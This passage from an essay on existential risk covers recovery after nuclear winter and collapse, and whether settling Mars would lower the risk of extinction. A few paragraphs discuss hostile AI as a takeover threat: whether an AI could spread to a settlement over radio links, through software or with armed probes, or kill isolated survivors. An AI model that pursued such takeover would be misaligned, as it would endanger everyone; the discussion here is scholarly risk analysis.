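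Less soot would mean fewer deaths, but the outcome could also be worse than Rodriguez assumed. She expected the cold to last ten years at most. The National Academies' report mentions that soot and cooling could change snow and ice enough to cause long-lasting ice-age conditions. If that happened, survivors would need to live without normal farming for far longer than any store of food could last.

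Human choices also affect the number of deaths. Xia and colleagues assumed that countries would stop trading food and adapt only in limited ways. *Food system adaptation and maintaining trade could mitigate global famine* (Rivers, Hinge and colleagues, 2024) modelled the same 150 million tonnes of soot with and without trade. If trade continued and people quickly adopted emergency foods, the world could plausibly feed everyone. If trade stopped, 32 to 85 per cent of people would face famine even with several of those foods. Trade may be hard to maintain, however. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*, a post on the blog Existential Crunch, describes later research suggesting that even a smaller nuclear war would severely disrupt it.

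### Emergency foods

The world stores only about six months' worth of food, so survivors would need new sources quickly. *Resilient foods for preventing global famine* (García Martínez, Behr and colleagues, 2025) reviews the possible sources. The largest early gain would come from eating crops that people now feed to animals or turn into fuel. A chicken needs about eight calories of feed for each calorie of meat it yields, and cattle need more than 30.

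| Source of food | What it needs | Estimated contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Crops now used for feed and biofuel, with rationing and less waste | Transport and firm government | Raises supply in a severe nuclear winter from 15% to 51% of world need |
| Simple greenhouses | Timber, plastic film and some sunlight | About 30% of world need after the first year |
| Milk from cattle fed on grass and straw | Pasture and hardy breeds | About 8.5% of world need |
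| Cold-tolerant crops moved towards the tropics | Seed, training and transport | Food for hundreds of millions of people |
| Sugar from wood | Converted paper mills, breweries and ethanol plants | Up to 52% of US calories |
| Bacteria grown on natural gas | Gas, electricity and new factories | All US calories, in principle |

These figures come from different studies and cannot simply be added together, because some of the measures would compete for land, transport and fuel.

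The last two rows come from *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture*, which assumes that every crop dies while industry keeps running. If that happened in September, just before the main harvests, food stocks in the United States would last 21 to 22 months if everyone lived on 2,100 calories a day and ate the grain now meant for animals. Factories that fed the whole country on bacteria would cost about $530 billion and use 16 per cent of its natural gas and 6 per cent of its electricity. People would also need supplements, because the bacteria are not a complete diet. Growing the same calories as crops under lamps would take almost seven times as much electricity as the country generates. Adin Richards, who wrote the paper, chose the United States because it has unusually large stocks and a broad industry, so the result is a best case, and few other countries could wait nearly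 two years for factories.

García Martínez and colleagues point out that a full nuclear war could remove sunlight and industry together. Without industry, the gas-fed bacteria would be unavailable and the greenhouses would be hard to build, so people would have to rely on food grown nearby. *Resilience to abrupt global catastrophic risks disrupting trade* (2025) examines Palmerston North, a New Zealand city of median size by world standards. Its gardens, parks and other urban land could feed only about a fifth of the residents, and the rest would need fields just outside the city.

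Most of these foods have never been tested under disaster conditions, and García Martínez and colleagues call for many such tests. The foods probably matter less for preventing extinction than for saving lives and keeping industry going. A country that could feed its engineers through the dark years might not need to rebuild from scratch.

### What survivors would inherit

Rodriguez also drafted an essay on recovery in 2019 and 2020 and posted it two years later, warning that parts were likely to be substantially wrong. She considers a hard case where survivors lose both farming and industry and live by foraging.

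Rodriguez is confident that survivors would farm again, because people in several parts of the world took up farming independently after the last ice age ended. Industry is harder to judge because it arose only once, in eighteenth-century Britain, and then spread. Some historians think that the Roman Empire or Song-dynasty China came close to industrialising, while others think that Britain had a rare combination of cheap coal, high wages, colonies and a culture that rewarded invention. Her best guess is an average of 10,000 years between farming and industry, but the average might be nearer 90,000 years if Britain was very lucky to industrialise when it did.

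Survivors would have a head start on the first farmers. Modern crops yield much more than their wild ancestors, and survivors could learn how engines work even from a broken one. Rodriguez, drawing on the work of the astrobiologist Lewis Dartnell, thinks that people with good seed, manure, crop rotation and simple machines could reach the level of Britain after its agricultural revolution, when one farm worker could feed five others, who could then make tools or teach. With these advantages, she expects recovery to take 100 to 3,700 years, or 1,000 to 33,000 on more pessimistic assumptions.

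Some of this inheritance would not last. Stored seed dies within decades, so somebody would have to keep sowing the crops. Seed vaults could help only survivors who could reach one. Alexander Rose makes a similar point about engineering in the Long Now Foundation's *How hard would it be to restart civilization from scratch*. He notes that Rome's aqueducts were still standing after it fell, but were worthless without a society to maintain them.

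Rodriguez converts her waiting times into odds of recovery between 97 and 99.99 per cent. She does this by estimating the chance that a natural disaster would kill everyone before recovery, using a rate of one extinction per 870,000 years, based on how long the genus *Homo* has existed. The calculation assumes that survivors would eventually recover unless they went extinct. But a lack of fuel or a tolerable climate could prevent recovery, and old weapons or engineered germs might make extinction more likely than it was for early humans.

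Her main reason for second thoughts is the climate. Farming began during an unusually stable period, and survivors might face a much hotter world that took hundreds of thousands of years to cool. In the note she added in 2022, she wrote that she now thought lasting stagnation somewhat more likely. *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction* (2023), a chapter by Luke Kemp, who studies how societies collapse, explains that some parts of the climate system have thresholds beyond which a change sustains itself, such as the melting of the Greenland ice sheet. Of 16 such parts in one recent assessment, six are highly likely to pass their thresholds at 1.5 to 2 °C of warming. This would not rule out farming, but coasts and rainfall would keep shifting for centuries while people tried to settle.

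Jeffrey Ladish is more hopeful about milder disasters. After several months of research, he came to think that a collapse within the next hundred years has a probability above 1 per cent in several scenarios, but that most of them would end in full recovery within decades or a couple of centuries (Ladish 2020, *Update on civilizational collapse research*). His timescale differs from Rodriguez's largely because of the starting point. If some countries keep their schools, farms and machine shops, survivors mostly have to repair what was damaged.

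### Industry without easy coal

Dartnell argued in a 2015 essay that people might be able to rebuild an industrial society without fossil fuels, but that it would be extremely difficult. He told 80,000 Hours that people have already dug up the coal and oil that were easiest to reach, so a new civilisation would have to develop along a different path.

Industry needs a great deal of heat to make materials such as steel, glass, bricks and cement. Coal supplied it without taking up farmland, and coke, which is baked coal, also removes the oxygen from iron ore. The historian E. A. Wrigley calculated that replacing the coal used in England and Wales with wood would have required woodland covering 13 per cent of their land in 1750, about 35 per cent in 1800 and about 150 per cent in 1850.

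Dartnell's alternative relies on knowledge that eighteenth-century Britons did not have. Survivors who understood generators could attach them to windmills and waterwheels and go straight to electric light and motors. Isegoria's *Can civilisation reboot without fossil fuels?* reproduces a passage in which Dartnell concedes that mirrors that focus sunlight cannot easily reach blast-furnace temperatures, so people would still have to burn something. That could be wood, since Brazil makes some of its iron with charcoal from eucalyptus plantations.

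Wrigley's figures are less discouraging for a small population. The woodland he calculated for 1850 comes to about one hectare per person, while 80 million survivors would have around 50 hectares of forest each, so the amount of wood would not be the problem at first. But people can dig coal from a single mine, whereas they have to cut wood over a wide area, haul it and turn it into charcoal. A society of subsistence farmers may not have the labour for that. The lack of easy coal would therefore probably slow the return of industry rather than prevent it, and the shortage would get worse as the population grew.

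Some thick seams of coal remain near the surface, for example in Wyoming, and MacAskill wants people to leave such coal in the ground, partly so that survivors of a collapse could use it to rebuild. Metal would be less of a problem than fuel. Miners have used up many of the richest ores, but buildings, vehicles and machines now contain over 20 billion tonnes of steel, or more than 250 tonnes for each of 80 million survivors. Much of it would rust within a few centuries, which is another reason a quick recovery would be easier than a slow one.

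Kemp is less sure that people could recover. In a 2019 essay for BBC Future, he compared civilisation to a ladder whose rungs drop away as people climb. A fall from a low rung does little harm, but a fall from high enough is fatal, and he thought nuclear weapons might already have brought people to that height. The image sums up the trap claim, but it fits rich countries better than places where smallholders still farm by hand. Haydn Belfield, who has written a chapter on collapse and recovery, sides with the optimists. In a comment on A Happier World's page, he says his basic conclusion is that humanity is unlikely to go extinct after a collapse or to fail to recover from one.

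### More than one collapse

Even a good chance of recovery may not be enough if civilisation collapses repeatedly. If the chance of recovering from each collapse is r, the chance of recovering from n in a row is r^n. When r is 90 per cent, this chance falls below one half after seven collapses and is about 35 per cent after ten. When r is 99 per cent, it is still about 90 per cent after ten, so a small difference in r matters much more over many collapses than over one.

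Assuming a constant rate of recovery could be too optimistic, because each new industrial society would use up more of the accessible coal and ore, and coal takes millions of years to form. If the chance of recovery fell by two percentage points each time, from 90 per cent for the first collapse to 72 per cent for the tenth, the chance of recovering from all ten would be about 12 per cent. Long-lived damage, such as warming or the loss of wild species, could also build up from one collapse to the next.

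It could also be too pessimistic. A society that had recovered once would know that recovery was possible, and might have kept better archives, more varied crops and the skills to run industry on wood and wind. If the chance of failure started at 10 per cent and halved after every recovery, the chance of recovering from all ten collapses would be about 81 per cent.

Uncertainty about the recovery rate also raises the chance of recovering from repeated collapses. If the rate is equally likely to be 99 or 81 per cent, the chance of recovering from one collapse is 90 per cent on average. But the chance of recovering from ten in a row is the average of 90 and 12 per cent, or about 51 per cent. This is higher than the 35 per cent that would apply if each collapse independently had a known 90 per cent chance of recovery, because a world that recovers from the first few collapses is probably one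 where recovery is easy. There is also no evidence that a civilisation would collapse ten times. It might become sturdy enough to stop collapsing, or the first collapse might lead to extinction.

### Irreversible for most people, but not for the species

A sudden loss of crops and machines would kill most people, but the species would very probably survive. Dependence on them can therefore be a trap for most people but not for the species as a whole.

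Civilisation as a whole looks very likely to regain farming and likely to regain industry, but billions of people would die and recovery could take anywhere from decades to thousands of years. The estimate for industry is the least certain, because people have built an industrial society from nothing only once, with a stable climate and easily mined coal.

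## How settling other worlds could lower the risk of extinction

People who want to settle other worlds for safety are worried about disasters that would kill everyone on Earth, which are rarer than collapses.

The physicist Stephen Hawking told the *Daily Telegraph* in 2001 that he did not expect humanity to survive another thousand years unless it spread into space, because too many accidents can happen to life on a single planet. He worried more about a virus made in a small laboratory than about nuclear weapons. Elon Musk, the founder of SpaceX, wrote in 2017 that people could either stay on Earth until something wiped them out or learn to live on several planets. He proposed a city of about a million people on Mars, which he thought could support itself 40 to 100 years after the first ship left. In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, the Belgrade astronomer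 Milan Ćirković argues more generally that life on Earth is one connected system, which makes it more fragile than several separate ones would be.

Critics ask whom a settlement would save. The philosopher James Johnson-Schwartz and several colleagues point out that if everyone on Earth died, the direct beneficiaries would be the settlers and their descendants. Ćirković (2026), in *We the Living*, answers that nobody would ask this about a lifeboat, and that people should first find out whether the refuge works. He also compares the critics to someone who doubts that eradicating smallpox benefited humanity as a whole. The lifeboat comparison seems fair, but the smallpox comparison is weaker because eradication protected people everywhere, while a settlement on Mars would protect nobody on Earth. A settlement would matter mainly to people who care whether humanity continues after them.

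Some philosophers think lowering the risk of extinction is reason enough to settle other worlds. Ian Stoner has argued that people should not colonise Mars, because doing so would breach a duty to conserve places of scientific value and nothing outweighs that duty. Gottlieb (2019), in *Space Colonization and Existential Risk*, replies that other considerations outweigh it.

### The arithmetic of a second world

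If each of n worlds independently has a probability p of losing all its people in a given century, the probability that all n do so in the same century is pⁿ, the same calculation as for Rodriguez's separate groups of survivors. If p is 1 per cent, that is 1 in 10,000 for two worlds and 1 in a million for three.

The difference grows over time. One world would have about a 37 per cent chance of lasting 100 centuries, while people on two worlds would have about a 99 per cent chance, provided that survivors always resettled a dead world before the next century began. In *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, Sandberg and Armstrong (2012) show that no fixed number of copies of anything can last forever, because even a tiny risk of losing them all comes up eventually. But the number of copies needs to grow only very slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of time.

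For example, if the risk of extinction on each world were 1 per cent a century, people could live on one world for the first 100 centuries, two until the 1,000th, three until the 10,000th, and so on. Their chance of surviving indefinitely would be about one in three. If they had the second world from the start, it would be about nine in ten, so nearly all the benefit comes from adding one more world early.

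These figures are too optimistic about Mars, where a young settlement would be much more likely to die out than the population on Earth. If Earth had a 1 per cent risk and the settlement a 50 per cent risk, the chance of losing both would be 0.5 per cent, so the settlement would only halve the risk of extinction.

As with the groups of survivors, the result depends heavily on independence. Suppose again that each of two worlds has a 1 per cent risk, but that a tenth of it comes from causes that would strike both, such as a war between them. Those shared causes have a 0.1 per cent chance of killing everyone on both worlds. The remaining 0.9 per cent on each world is independent, so the chance of losing both that way is about 0.008 per cent. The total is about 0.11 per cent, roughly eleven times the 0.01 per cent for fully independent worlds. A third world exposed to the same shared causes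 would lower it only to about 0.1 per cent. Sandberg and Armstrong expect most of the danger in practice to come from risks that affect every copy alike, and beyond a certain point further copies add nothing.

In *The Precipice*, Ord accepts that people would probably survive indefinitely if they kept settling worlds with independent risks. His main objection is that this argument covers only independent risks. Disease, war, tyranny and bad values that become permanent are more likely to affect one world if they affect another. Hostile AI would probably affect them all.

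One reply is that imperfect correlation still leaves some protection, and the amount is easy to work out. Let ρ be the correlation between the two losses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always happen together. The chance of losing both worlds is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

With p at 1 per cent and ρ at 0.1, this again gives about 0.11 per cent. Compared with living on Earth alone, having a second world cuts the risk by a share of (1 − ρ)(1 − p). When p is small, that is about 90 per cent of the risk if ρ is 0.1, half of it if ρ is 0.5, and none of it if ρ is 1. This is consistent with Ord's view that settlement is helpful but insufficient. The main uncertainty is the size of ρ, which depends on the danger.

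### Which dangers distance would stop

Ord's 2020 estimates are a convenient starting point. They are one person's judgement of the chance of each catastrophe within 100 years, and they cover permanent ruin as well as extinction.

| Danger | Ord's estimate | What could carry it to Mars |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 | Nothing |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 | Nothing |
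| Natural pandemic | 1 in 10,000 | Infected passengers or cargo |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | Nothing, though supplies might stop |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | Missiles or sabotage, and supplies might stop |
| Lasting tyranny | No separate figure | Control of ships, supplies and communications |
| Engineered pandemic | 1 in 30 | Infected passengers or cargo, perhaps sent on purpose |
| Hostile AI | 1 in 10 | Radio links, software and spacecraft |

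A settlement that was ready today and cancelled all the risk in the first five rows would lower Ord's total of one in six (nearly 17 per cent) by about 0.2 percentage points. If it also halved the risk from engineered pandemics, the total would fall by another 1.7 points. So on Ord's figures, a settlement's value this century depends mostly on whether it could escape an engineered pandemic.

Distance protects best against natural disasters. Ćirković uses a traditional estimate that an asteroid large enough to kill everyone strikes about once in 100 million years, and adds that the largest volcanic eruptions are about twice as frequent. Earth may stay habitable for roughly another billion years, so a species that never left would face about 30 such events. He admits that nobody has studied well enough whether a large impact would kill everyone. Even if it would, the chance of such an event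 in a given century is only about three in a million. The argument from natural disasters is therefore strong over geological time but gives little reason to hurry.

A settlement in the Solar System would not protect against every natural danger. Ćirković mentions an old neutron star or black hole on a collision course with the Solar System, which only people living around another star would escape. Such disasters may at least give warning. *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* describes astronomical events as predictable, unlike the development of civilisations.

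It is harder to judge how much settlements would lower the risk from pandemics. A voyage to Mars takes six to nine months with current rockets, and good opportunities to leave come only about every 26 months. Most infections would become apparent on the way, so the settlers could refuse to let a sick crew land. That should stop a natural disease, and probably an engineered one that escaped by accident. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that it would stop a deliberate attack. In *High risk, low reward*, he asks whether people who could design a pandemic that kills everyone on Earth would be unable to get the pathogen to other planets. They could, for instance, hide it in cargo before releasing it on Earth. The settlers would also have to keep out crop diseases, since their crops would be few and uniform.

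Fallout and soot from a nuclear war on Earth could not reach Mars, and the combatants would have little reason to attack it unless it had taken sides. Rendall (2024) argues in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, a reply to Thorstad, that distance makes war difficult and removes reasons to fight. He suggests that Bolivia and Bhutan do not go to war because they have so little to do with each other. The main danger to settlers from a war on Earth would be indirect. Turyshev notes that conflict can disrupt the launches and institutions that keep a refuge going. That would be fatal to settlers who still needed deliveries from Earth.

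Tyranny could spread within the Solar System fairly easily. A radio message takes 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars, and Ćirković considers delays of minutes or hours trivial for a government. He compares delays of years or decades, as between neighbouring stars, to those in ancient empires. Rulers on Earth could give orders to Mars much as they do to a distant province, and settlers who depended on shipments from Earth would find it hard to refuse. A self-sufficient settlement would have a better chance of independence, and Rendall expects some groups to leave Earth to gain it.

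Hostile AI is the danger people disagree about most. *Vanity Fair* reported in 2017 that Musk had told Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind, that Mars would be a place to escape to if AI turned on humanity. Hassabis answered that the AI would follow. Thorstad agrees, and finds it hard to imagine a machine that could control all life on Earth but not defeat a few colonists. Rendall replies that an AI cannot take over a settlement through its computers unless someone there receives its messages. Some settlers would cut off contact, Rendall argues, and some might have their own advanced AI to guard against trickery.

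In the discussion under *Space settlement and the time of perils*, one reader objects that an AI could send armed probes to other planets, which would be easier to attack because they are so much less habitable. The reader also asks why an AI would bother to kill the isolated people of North Sentinel Island in the Indian Ocean. If it left them alone, Earth would still have survivors and the settlement would be unnecessary. If it killed them, perhaps to get every resource it could, it would have the same reason to go to Mars. A settlement would help only in cases between these two, for example if an AI made Earth uninhabitable as a side effect of its own projects and never expanded further.

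The last danger on Ord's list of shared risks is vacuum collapse, a hypothetical change in empty space that would destroy everything it reached. It would spread at close to the speed of light, so distance would only delay it. Ćirković considers it pure speculation that space could be unstable in this way.

### The settlement has to exist first

However well distance works, a settlement founded after the disaster is no use. Turyshev's formula takes account of this. He writes f_E(t) for the probability per year that Earth loses its whole population at time t. The other quantity, q_X(t), is the chance that a settlement is working independently at that time and then survives alone. Over a period of T years, the settlement lowers the chance of total extinction by

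∫₀ᵀ f_E(t) q_X(t) dt

The integral multiplies the chance of disaster on each date up to T by the chance that the settlement would carry on, and adds up the results.

In Turyshev's example, there is a 1 per cent risk of losing Earth, spread evenly over a century. A settlement takes 30 years to become independent and offers no protection until then. After that, it has a 90 per cent chance of surviving the loss of Earth. The remaining 70 years carry 0.7 percentage points of the risk, so the settlement lowers the chance of extinction by 0.63 percentage points. Ignoring the building time would give 0.90. Turyshev chose these numbers to show how much the delay matters, not as forecasts.

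Real delays could be much longer. Even on Musk's schedule, the benefit in this example would be 0.54 percentage points if independence came 40 years after the first ship, and zero within the century if it came 100 years after. The benefit also depends on when the danger comes. If half of the 1 per cent risk fell within the first 30 years, Turyshev's settlement would remove only 0.45 points.

*Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024) describes a race between the development of AI and the settlement of other planets. By some predictions AI could surpass human intelligence within a few decades, while a self-sustaining civilisation on several planets may take many decades or even centuries. The paper also suggests that people could study advanced AI on isolated outposts without risking everyone at once, but the outposts would have to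 exist before the AI did.

A settlement might be useful before it was fully independent. Another reader of Rendall's post points out that it would only have to outlast the disaster and then send people back to Earth. This seems plausible for some disasters, such as a pandemic that killed everyone on Earth but left its air, water, farmland and huge stocks of goods. The settlers would need enough stores to last until it was safe to return, ships they could launch and land without help, and enough people to start again (Rodriguez's figure was 100 to 1,000). That is a lower standard than full self-sufficiency, though still far beyond anything people have built. Returning would not work if the danger remained on Earth, as a lasting pathogen or a hostile AI might.

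### Would settlement end a "time of perils"?

The astronomer Carl Sagan thought that any civilisation enters a "time of perils" when it invents technologies powerful enough to destroy it, and that some civilisations learn to control them and pass through safely. He also wrote that "every surviving civilization is obliged to become spacefaring", for the practical reason of staying alive.

Thorstad's interest in the idea comes from a puzzle about the value of preventing extinction. Suppose that each century of human existence has a value v and that the risk of extinction is r in every century. The expected value of the future is then

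v(1 − r)/r

If the risk of extinction is 20 per cent per century, the future is worth only four centuries, because people will probably not last much longer than that. At 0.1 per cent it is worth nearly a thousand. Reducing the risk in the present century alone by a fraction f gains fv, where v is the value of one century. This gain is never more than one century's worth, and it is the same whether the risk is high or low. A higher risk gives people more to prevent now, but it also means that whatever they save will probably not last.

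The result changes if the danger is temporary. If the risk is r for N centuries and then falls to a much lower level, the gain becomes

fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + r(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ f V_safe

Here V_safe is the expected value of the future once the danger has passed. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent per century during the perils, and someone cuts this century's risk by a tenth. If the perils last two centuries and the later risk is 0.1 per cent per century, the gain is worth 16 centuries. It falls to 2.8 centuries if the perils last ten, and to 1.6 if they last two but the later risk is 1 per cent. Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20 per cent chance of dying each day. That person should do everything possible to survive if the danger lasts one weekend, but if it lasts a year, they are almost sure to die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left.

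So anyone who thinks the risk is high now, and that reducing it has enormous value, needs the risk to fall soon and by a large amount. Thorstad does not believe settlement would achieve this. It would protect against natural disasters, but on Ord's figures these account for only 1 in 10,000 of a total risk of one in six. Thorstad grants that a civilisation spread over many stars might have years to prepare for dangers coming from elsewhere, but such a civilisation is many millennia away. The correlation formula supports his view. If Earth and Mars each had Ord's risk of one in six per century and a correlation of two thirds, the chance of losing both would be about 12 per cent. That is lower than the 17 per cent for one planet, but far above 0.1 per cent.

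Rendall answers that the risk doesn't have to fall everywhere, because humanity would have a long future even if only a minority of settlements survived. If three of ten settlements cut off all contact, and each of those three had a 20 per cent chance of lasting, the chance that at least one of them lasted would be about 49 per cent. In *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, Wright, Mullan and colleagues (2014) discuss why nobody has found alien civilisations. They warn against the "monocultural fallacy", the assumption that behaviour typical of one culture would hold for every culture at all times. By the same reasoning, it would be surprising if all of many settlements stayed in contact with Earth, but much less so if there were only one or two.

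People would also have to survive long enough to found settlements on other worlds. If the risk of extinction is 20 per cent a century, the chance of surviving ten centuries is about 11 per cent, and the chance of surviving 50 is about 1 in 70,000. When a reader raised this problem, Rendall replied that ten settlements within the Solar System might be enough, which would take less time. He also suggested that some settlements might give up modern technology, or lose it in a disaster, and survive for a long time in Neolithic conditions. That might work on a planet very much like Earth, but everyone on Mars would die without modern technology.

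Thorstad seems right about the next few centuries, and Rendall has a reasonable case about a distant future with many settlements. Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI might end the time of perils, for example by putting civilisation under a single manager able to control the risks, and Rendall considers this a serious omission. Thorstad is arguing against the claim that reducing the risk has astronomical value. A settlement that cut the danger by a quarter could still be worth a good deal, even though it would not end the time of perils.

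### What ecology suggests about spreading out

Many species live in scattered patches of habitat, such as ponds or meadows, and a local population in any of them may die out. In 1969 the ecologist Richard Levins worked out when such a species persists. Let X be the share of patches that have a population, c the rate at which an occupied patch founds new populations while most patches are empty, and e the rate at which populations die out. Then X changes over time by

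dX/dt = cX(1 − X) − eX

The factor 1 − X appears because colonists who land in an occupied patch do not start a new population. The share of occupied patches settles at 1 − e/c. If e equals or exceeds c, the species disappears, even if every patch is habitable.

Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues (2020), in *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect*, reached the same equation for civilisations that settle star systems. The settled share of suitable systems is 1 − T_l/T_s, where T_s is the average lifetime of a settlement and T_l is the average time it needs to launch a new one. If settlements lasted 1,000 years and each took 500 years to found another, half the suitable systems would be settled at any time. If each took more than 1,000 years, all the settlements would eventually die out. In this model, a settlement counts as dead once it stops launching ships, for whatever reason.

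To prevent human extinction, a colony on another world would have to do more than keep itself alive. People on Earth could refound a failed colony on Mars any number of times, but the colony is meant as a hedge in case they die out. The settlers would then have to found new settlements, or resettle Earth, before their own died out. Otherwise, the colony would only postpone extinction.

Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues ran 117 simulations, each with 10,000 moving star systems. In one, settlements lasted 125,000 years on average but needed about 210,000 to launch a successor, so the equation predicted that none would remain. Clusters survived anyway where suitable systems happened to be close together, because neighbours resettled each other after a collapse. A few pairs of systems with similar positions and motion kept resettling each other for far longer than any single settlement lasted.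 Earth and Mars could do the same if each were able to resettle the other.

This arrangement can fail when one cause affects every population at once. The Glanville fritillary, a butterfly, lives on the Åland islands in a network of about 4,000 dry meadows, most of them empty in any given year. Local populations die out constantly, and the butterfly persists because others found new ones. In the summer of 2018, a severe drought affected the whole of Åland. Erik van Bergen and colleagues reported that the butterfly's numbers fell to about a tenth of the previous year's, and that the features that usually predicted which local populations would die out did so less well. The species survived, but having thousands of meadows protected it much less against one drought than it would have against thousands of separate accidents.

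Jonathan Payne and Seth Finnegan studied fossils of sea-floor invertebrates spanning about 500 million years. In 2007 they reported that widespread genera (groups of closely related species) were more likely to survive during most of that time, even after allowing for how many species a genus had and how common it was. A wide range helped less in mass extinctions. They suggest that global disturbances struck animals with similar needs wherever they lived.

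In 1986, David Jablonski reported on the survival of clams and snails from around the time of the asteroid impact 66 million years ago. In ordinary times, genera did better if their individual species were widespread or if they had many species. Neither trait helped in the mass extinction, but genera whose species together covered a large area still survived more often. On land, this protection may have failed completely. Alexander Dunhill and Matthew Wills reported in 2015 that among land vertebrates of the Triassic and Jurassic periods, groups with wide ranges normally survived better, but this advantage weakened as the end-Triassic mass extinction approached and vanished during it.

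All of these animals lived on one planet with a shared atmosphere and connected oceans, so a single impact or series of eruptions could harm them everywhere. People on Mars would not depend on Earth's atmosphere or oceans, so the fossils give some support for settling a second planet as a hedge against natural disasters. They are weaker evidence that it would protect against war, engineered disease and AI, because people could carry these from one planet to another.

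## What a settlement needs to survive without Earth

To survive long after a disaster on Earth, people on Mars would have to live without deliveries, so they would depend on crops, microbes and machines more than any society on Earth does. A farming family that loses its tractor, fertiliser and electricity still has air, rain, soil and a growing season. Settlers would have to produce or recycle all of these and maintain the equipment for doing so.

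A settlement would have little spare air. Earth's atmosphere contains about 150,000 tonnes of oxygen for each person alive, and a person uses about 0.3 tonnes a year. Turyshev calculates that if nothing cleaned or renewed the air in a sealed settlement with 1,000 people and 100,000 cubic metres of air, carbon dioxide would reach ten times its outdoor level in about 16 hours and oxygen would fall by a seventh in under five days. A leak could remove air far faster. A room of 1,000 cubic metres with a hole ten centimetres square would lose a fifth of its pressure in two to three minutes.

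### How long the stores would last

Turyshev uses the same equation for every essential material:

dS/dt = P + I − L − C

S is the usable stock, P is local production and I is imports. L is whatever recycling fails to recover, and C is whatever growth ties up, such as the water that fills the pipes of a new greenhouse. When deliveries stop, I is zero, and the stock shrinks if losses and growth together exceed local production. It then lasts for

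(S − S_min) / (L + C − P)

years, where S_min is the least the settlement needs to keep working. The settlement as a whole can last only as long as the first essential item to run out.

Suppose 1,000 settlers each use 4 kilograms of water a day and recycle 98 per cent of it, the rate the International Space Station achieves for the water it collects. They lose 29.2 tonnes of water a year. Suppose also that their farms supply 99 per cent of their food, and that they can't make the seals for their pumps and airlocks. The water and food figures in this table come from Turyshev, and the seal figures are invented.

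| Item | Stock above the minimum | Yearly shortfall | Lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry food | 112 tonnes | 2.26 tonnes | 50 years |
| Water | 200 tonnes | 29.2 tonnes | 6.8 years |
| Seals | 300 kilograms | 200 kilograms | 1.5 years |

The settlement lasts 18 months before its seals run out, so a bigger water tank would make no difference. A workshop that made 100 kilograms of seals a year would double that to three years. If it made 200 kilograms a year, the supply of seals would last indefinitely and water would become the limit. Mining 29.2 tonnes of ice a year would remove that limit, even without perfect recycling.

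Some supplies expire before anyone uses them. The space station's portable blood analyser needs refrigerated cartridges that keep for six months. If one launch opportunity were missed, 52 months would pass between arrivals on Mars, and a fresh batch of cartridges would last for 12 per cent of that time. Of the 91 medicines on the station with known shelf lives, 54 were labelled to last three years or less. Many drugs work for some time after the date on the label, but doctors on Mars would need a way to check.

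Breakdowns matter too, even when the yearly totals balance. If a water recycler is down for ten days in every 35, it has 25 days to treat 35 days' worth of waste water, so it must be able to work at 1.4 times the normal rate. Otherwise the backlog grows with each failure until it overflows any tank.

### Replacing the machines

Equipment wears out, so settlers must keep replacing it. Turyshev assigns each resident 30 tonnes of it. Half is industrial machinery, vehicles and tools, and the rest covers living quarters, farms, power, cooling, life support and medicine. He assumes that different kinds last 10 to 50 years, so about 5 per cent wears out each year. A settlement of 1,000 people would need 1.5 tonnes of new equipment per resident each year, or 1.8 tonnes if its population grew by 1 per cent a year.

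If K is the amount of working equipment, P the amount added each year and δ the share that wears out, then

dK/dt = P − δK

The stock stops growing when wear equals new supply, at K = P/δ. Starting with 3,000 tonnes and adding 1,000 tonnes a year, the settlement would level off near 19,900 tonnes, short of the 30,000 it needs and enough to equip only about 660 people. With 3,000 tonnes a year, it would reach the target in about 13 years, compared with nine if nothing wore out. These results depend on Turyshev's estimates of equipment lifetimes, which nobody has measured on another world. Over the range he considers plausible, the 13 years could be anywhere from 11 to 60.

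Making all the new equipment on site would raise the settlement's average electricity use from 11.8 to 19.5 megawatts. Even 11.8 megawatts is 11.8 kilowatts per person, about twice the average in Iceland, which uses more electricity per person than any other country, partly because of its aluminium smelters. More than half of the 11.8 megawatts would power lamps for the crops, which on Earth can grow in sunlight. The food would contain less than 2 per cent of the energy used by the lamps.

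Turyshev points out that a settlement that makes 99 per cent of its equipment by weight may still be unable to survive without importing the last 1 per cent, such as electronics, catalysts and drugs. He describes a factory that makes 100 tonnes of goods a year. Over ten years it would cut deliveries from 1,000 tonnes to 419, including the factory itself, but it would still need 16 tonnes of materials and parts from Earth every year. To survive without Earth, a settlement's factories must make enough to supply each other and replace every essential item, including the factories themselves.

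Repair shops might be the best early investment. Suppose a settlement has 20 pumps that each fail about once in 30 years. It needs eight spares for a 99 per cent chance of lasting five years without deliveries, but only one if its workshop can repair a failed pump in five weeks. A faulty batch or contaminated water could still disable all the pumps together, much as a single pigment factory delayed several carmakers.

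### Sealed habitats on Earth

People have lived in sealed habitats on Earth for up to two years while plants and microbes renewed much of their air, water and food. The Soviet BIOS programme in Krasnoyarsk first used algae and plants to supply oxygen. Its third habitat, BIOS-3, finished in 1972, also grew food, and the crops took nutrients from the crew's urine (*Development of Nitrogen Recycling Strategies for Bioregenerative Life Support Systems in Space*). BIOS-3 was an underground steel structure of 315 cubic metres for up to three people, and its longest run lasted about six months. The crew recycled almost all of their air and most of their water, but they brought in dried meat and stored their solid waste instead of returning it to the crops, so the food cycle wasn't closed.

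Biosphere 2, in the Arizona desert, was much larger. Eight people lived there from 1991 to 1993 under 12,700 square metres of glass, with a farm and a small rainforest, savanna, marsh and ocean. According to *Supplementing Closed Ecological Life Support Systems with In-Situ Resources on the Moon*, the building was almost completely sealed and its generators supplied an average of 700 kilowatts, close to 90 per person. The farm covered 2,500 square metres, or more than 300 per person. Even so, the crew grew only about four-fifths of their food and lost a lot of weight. Most of the pollinating insects died.

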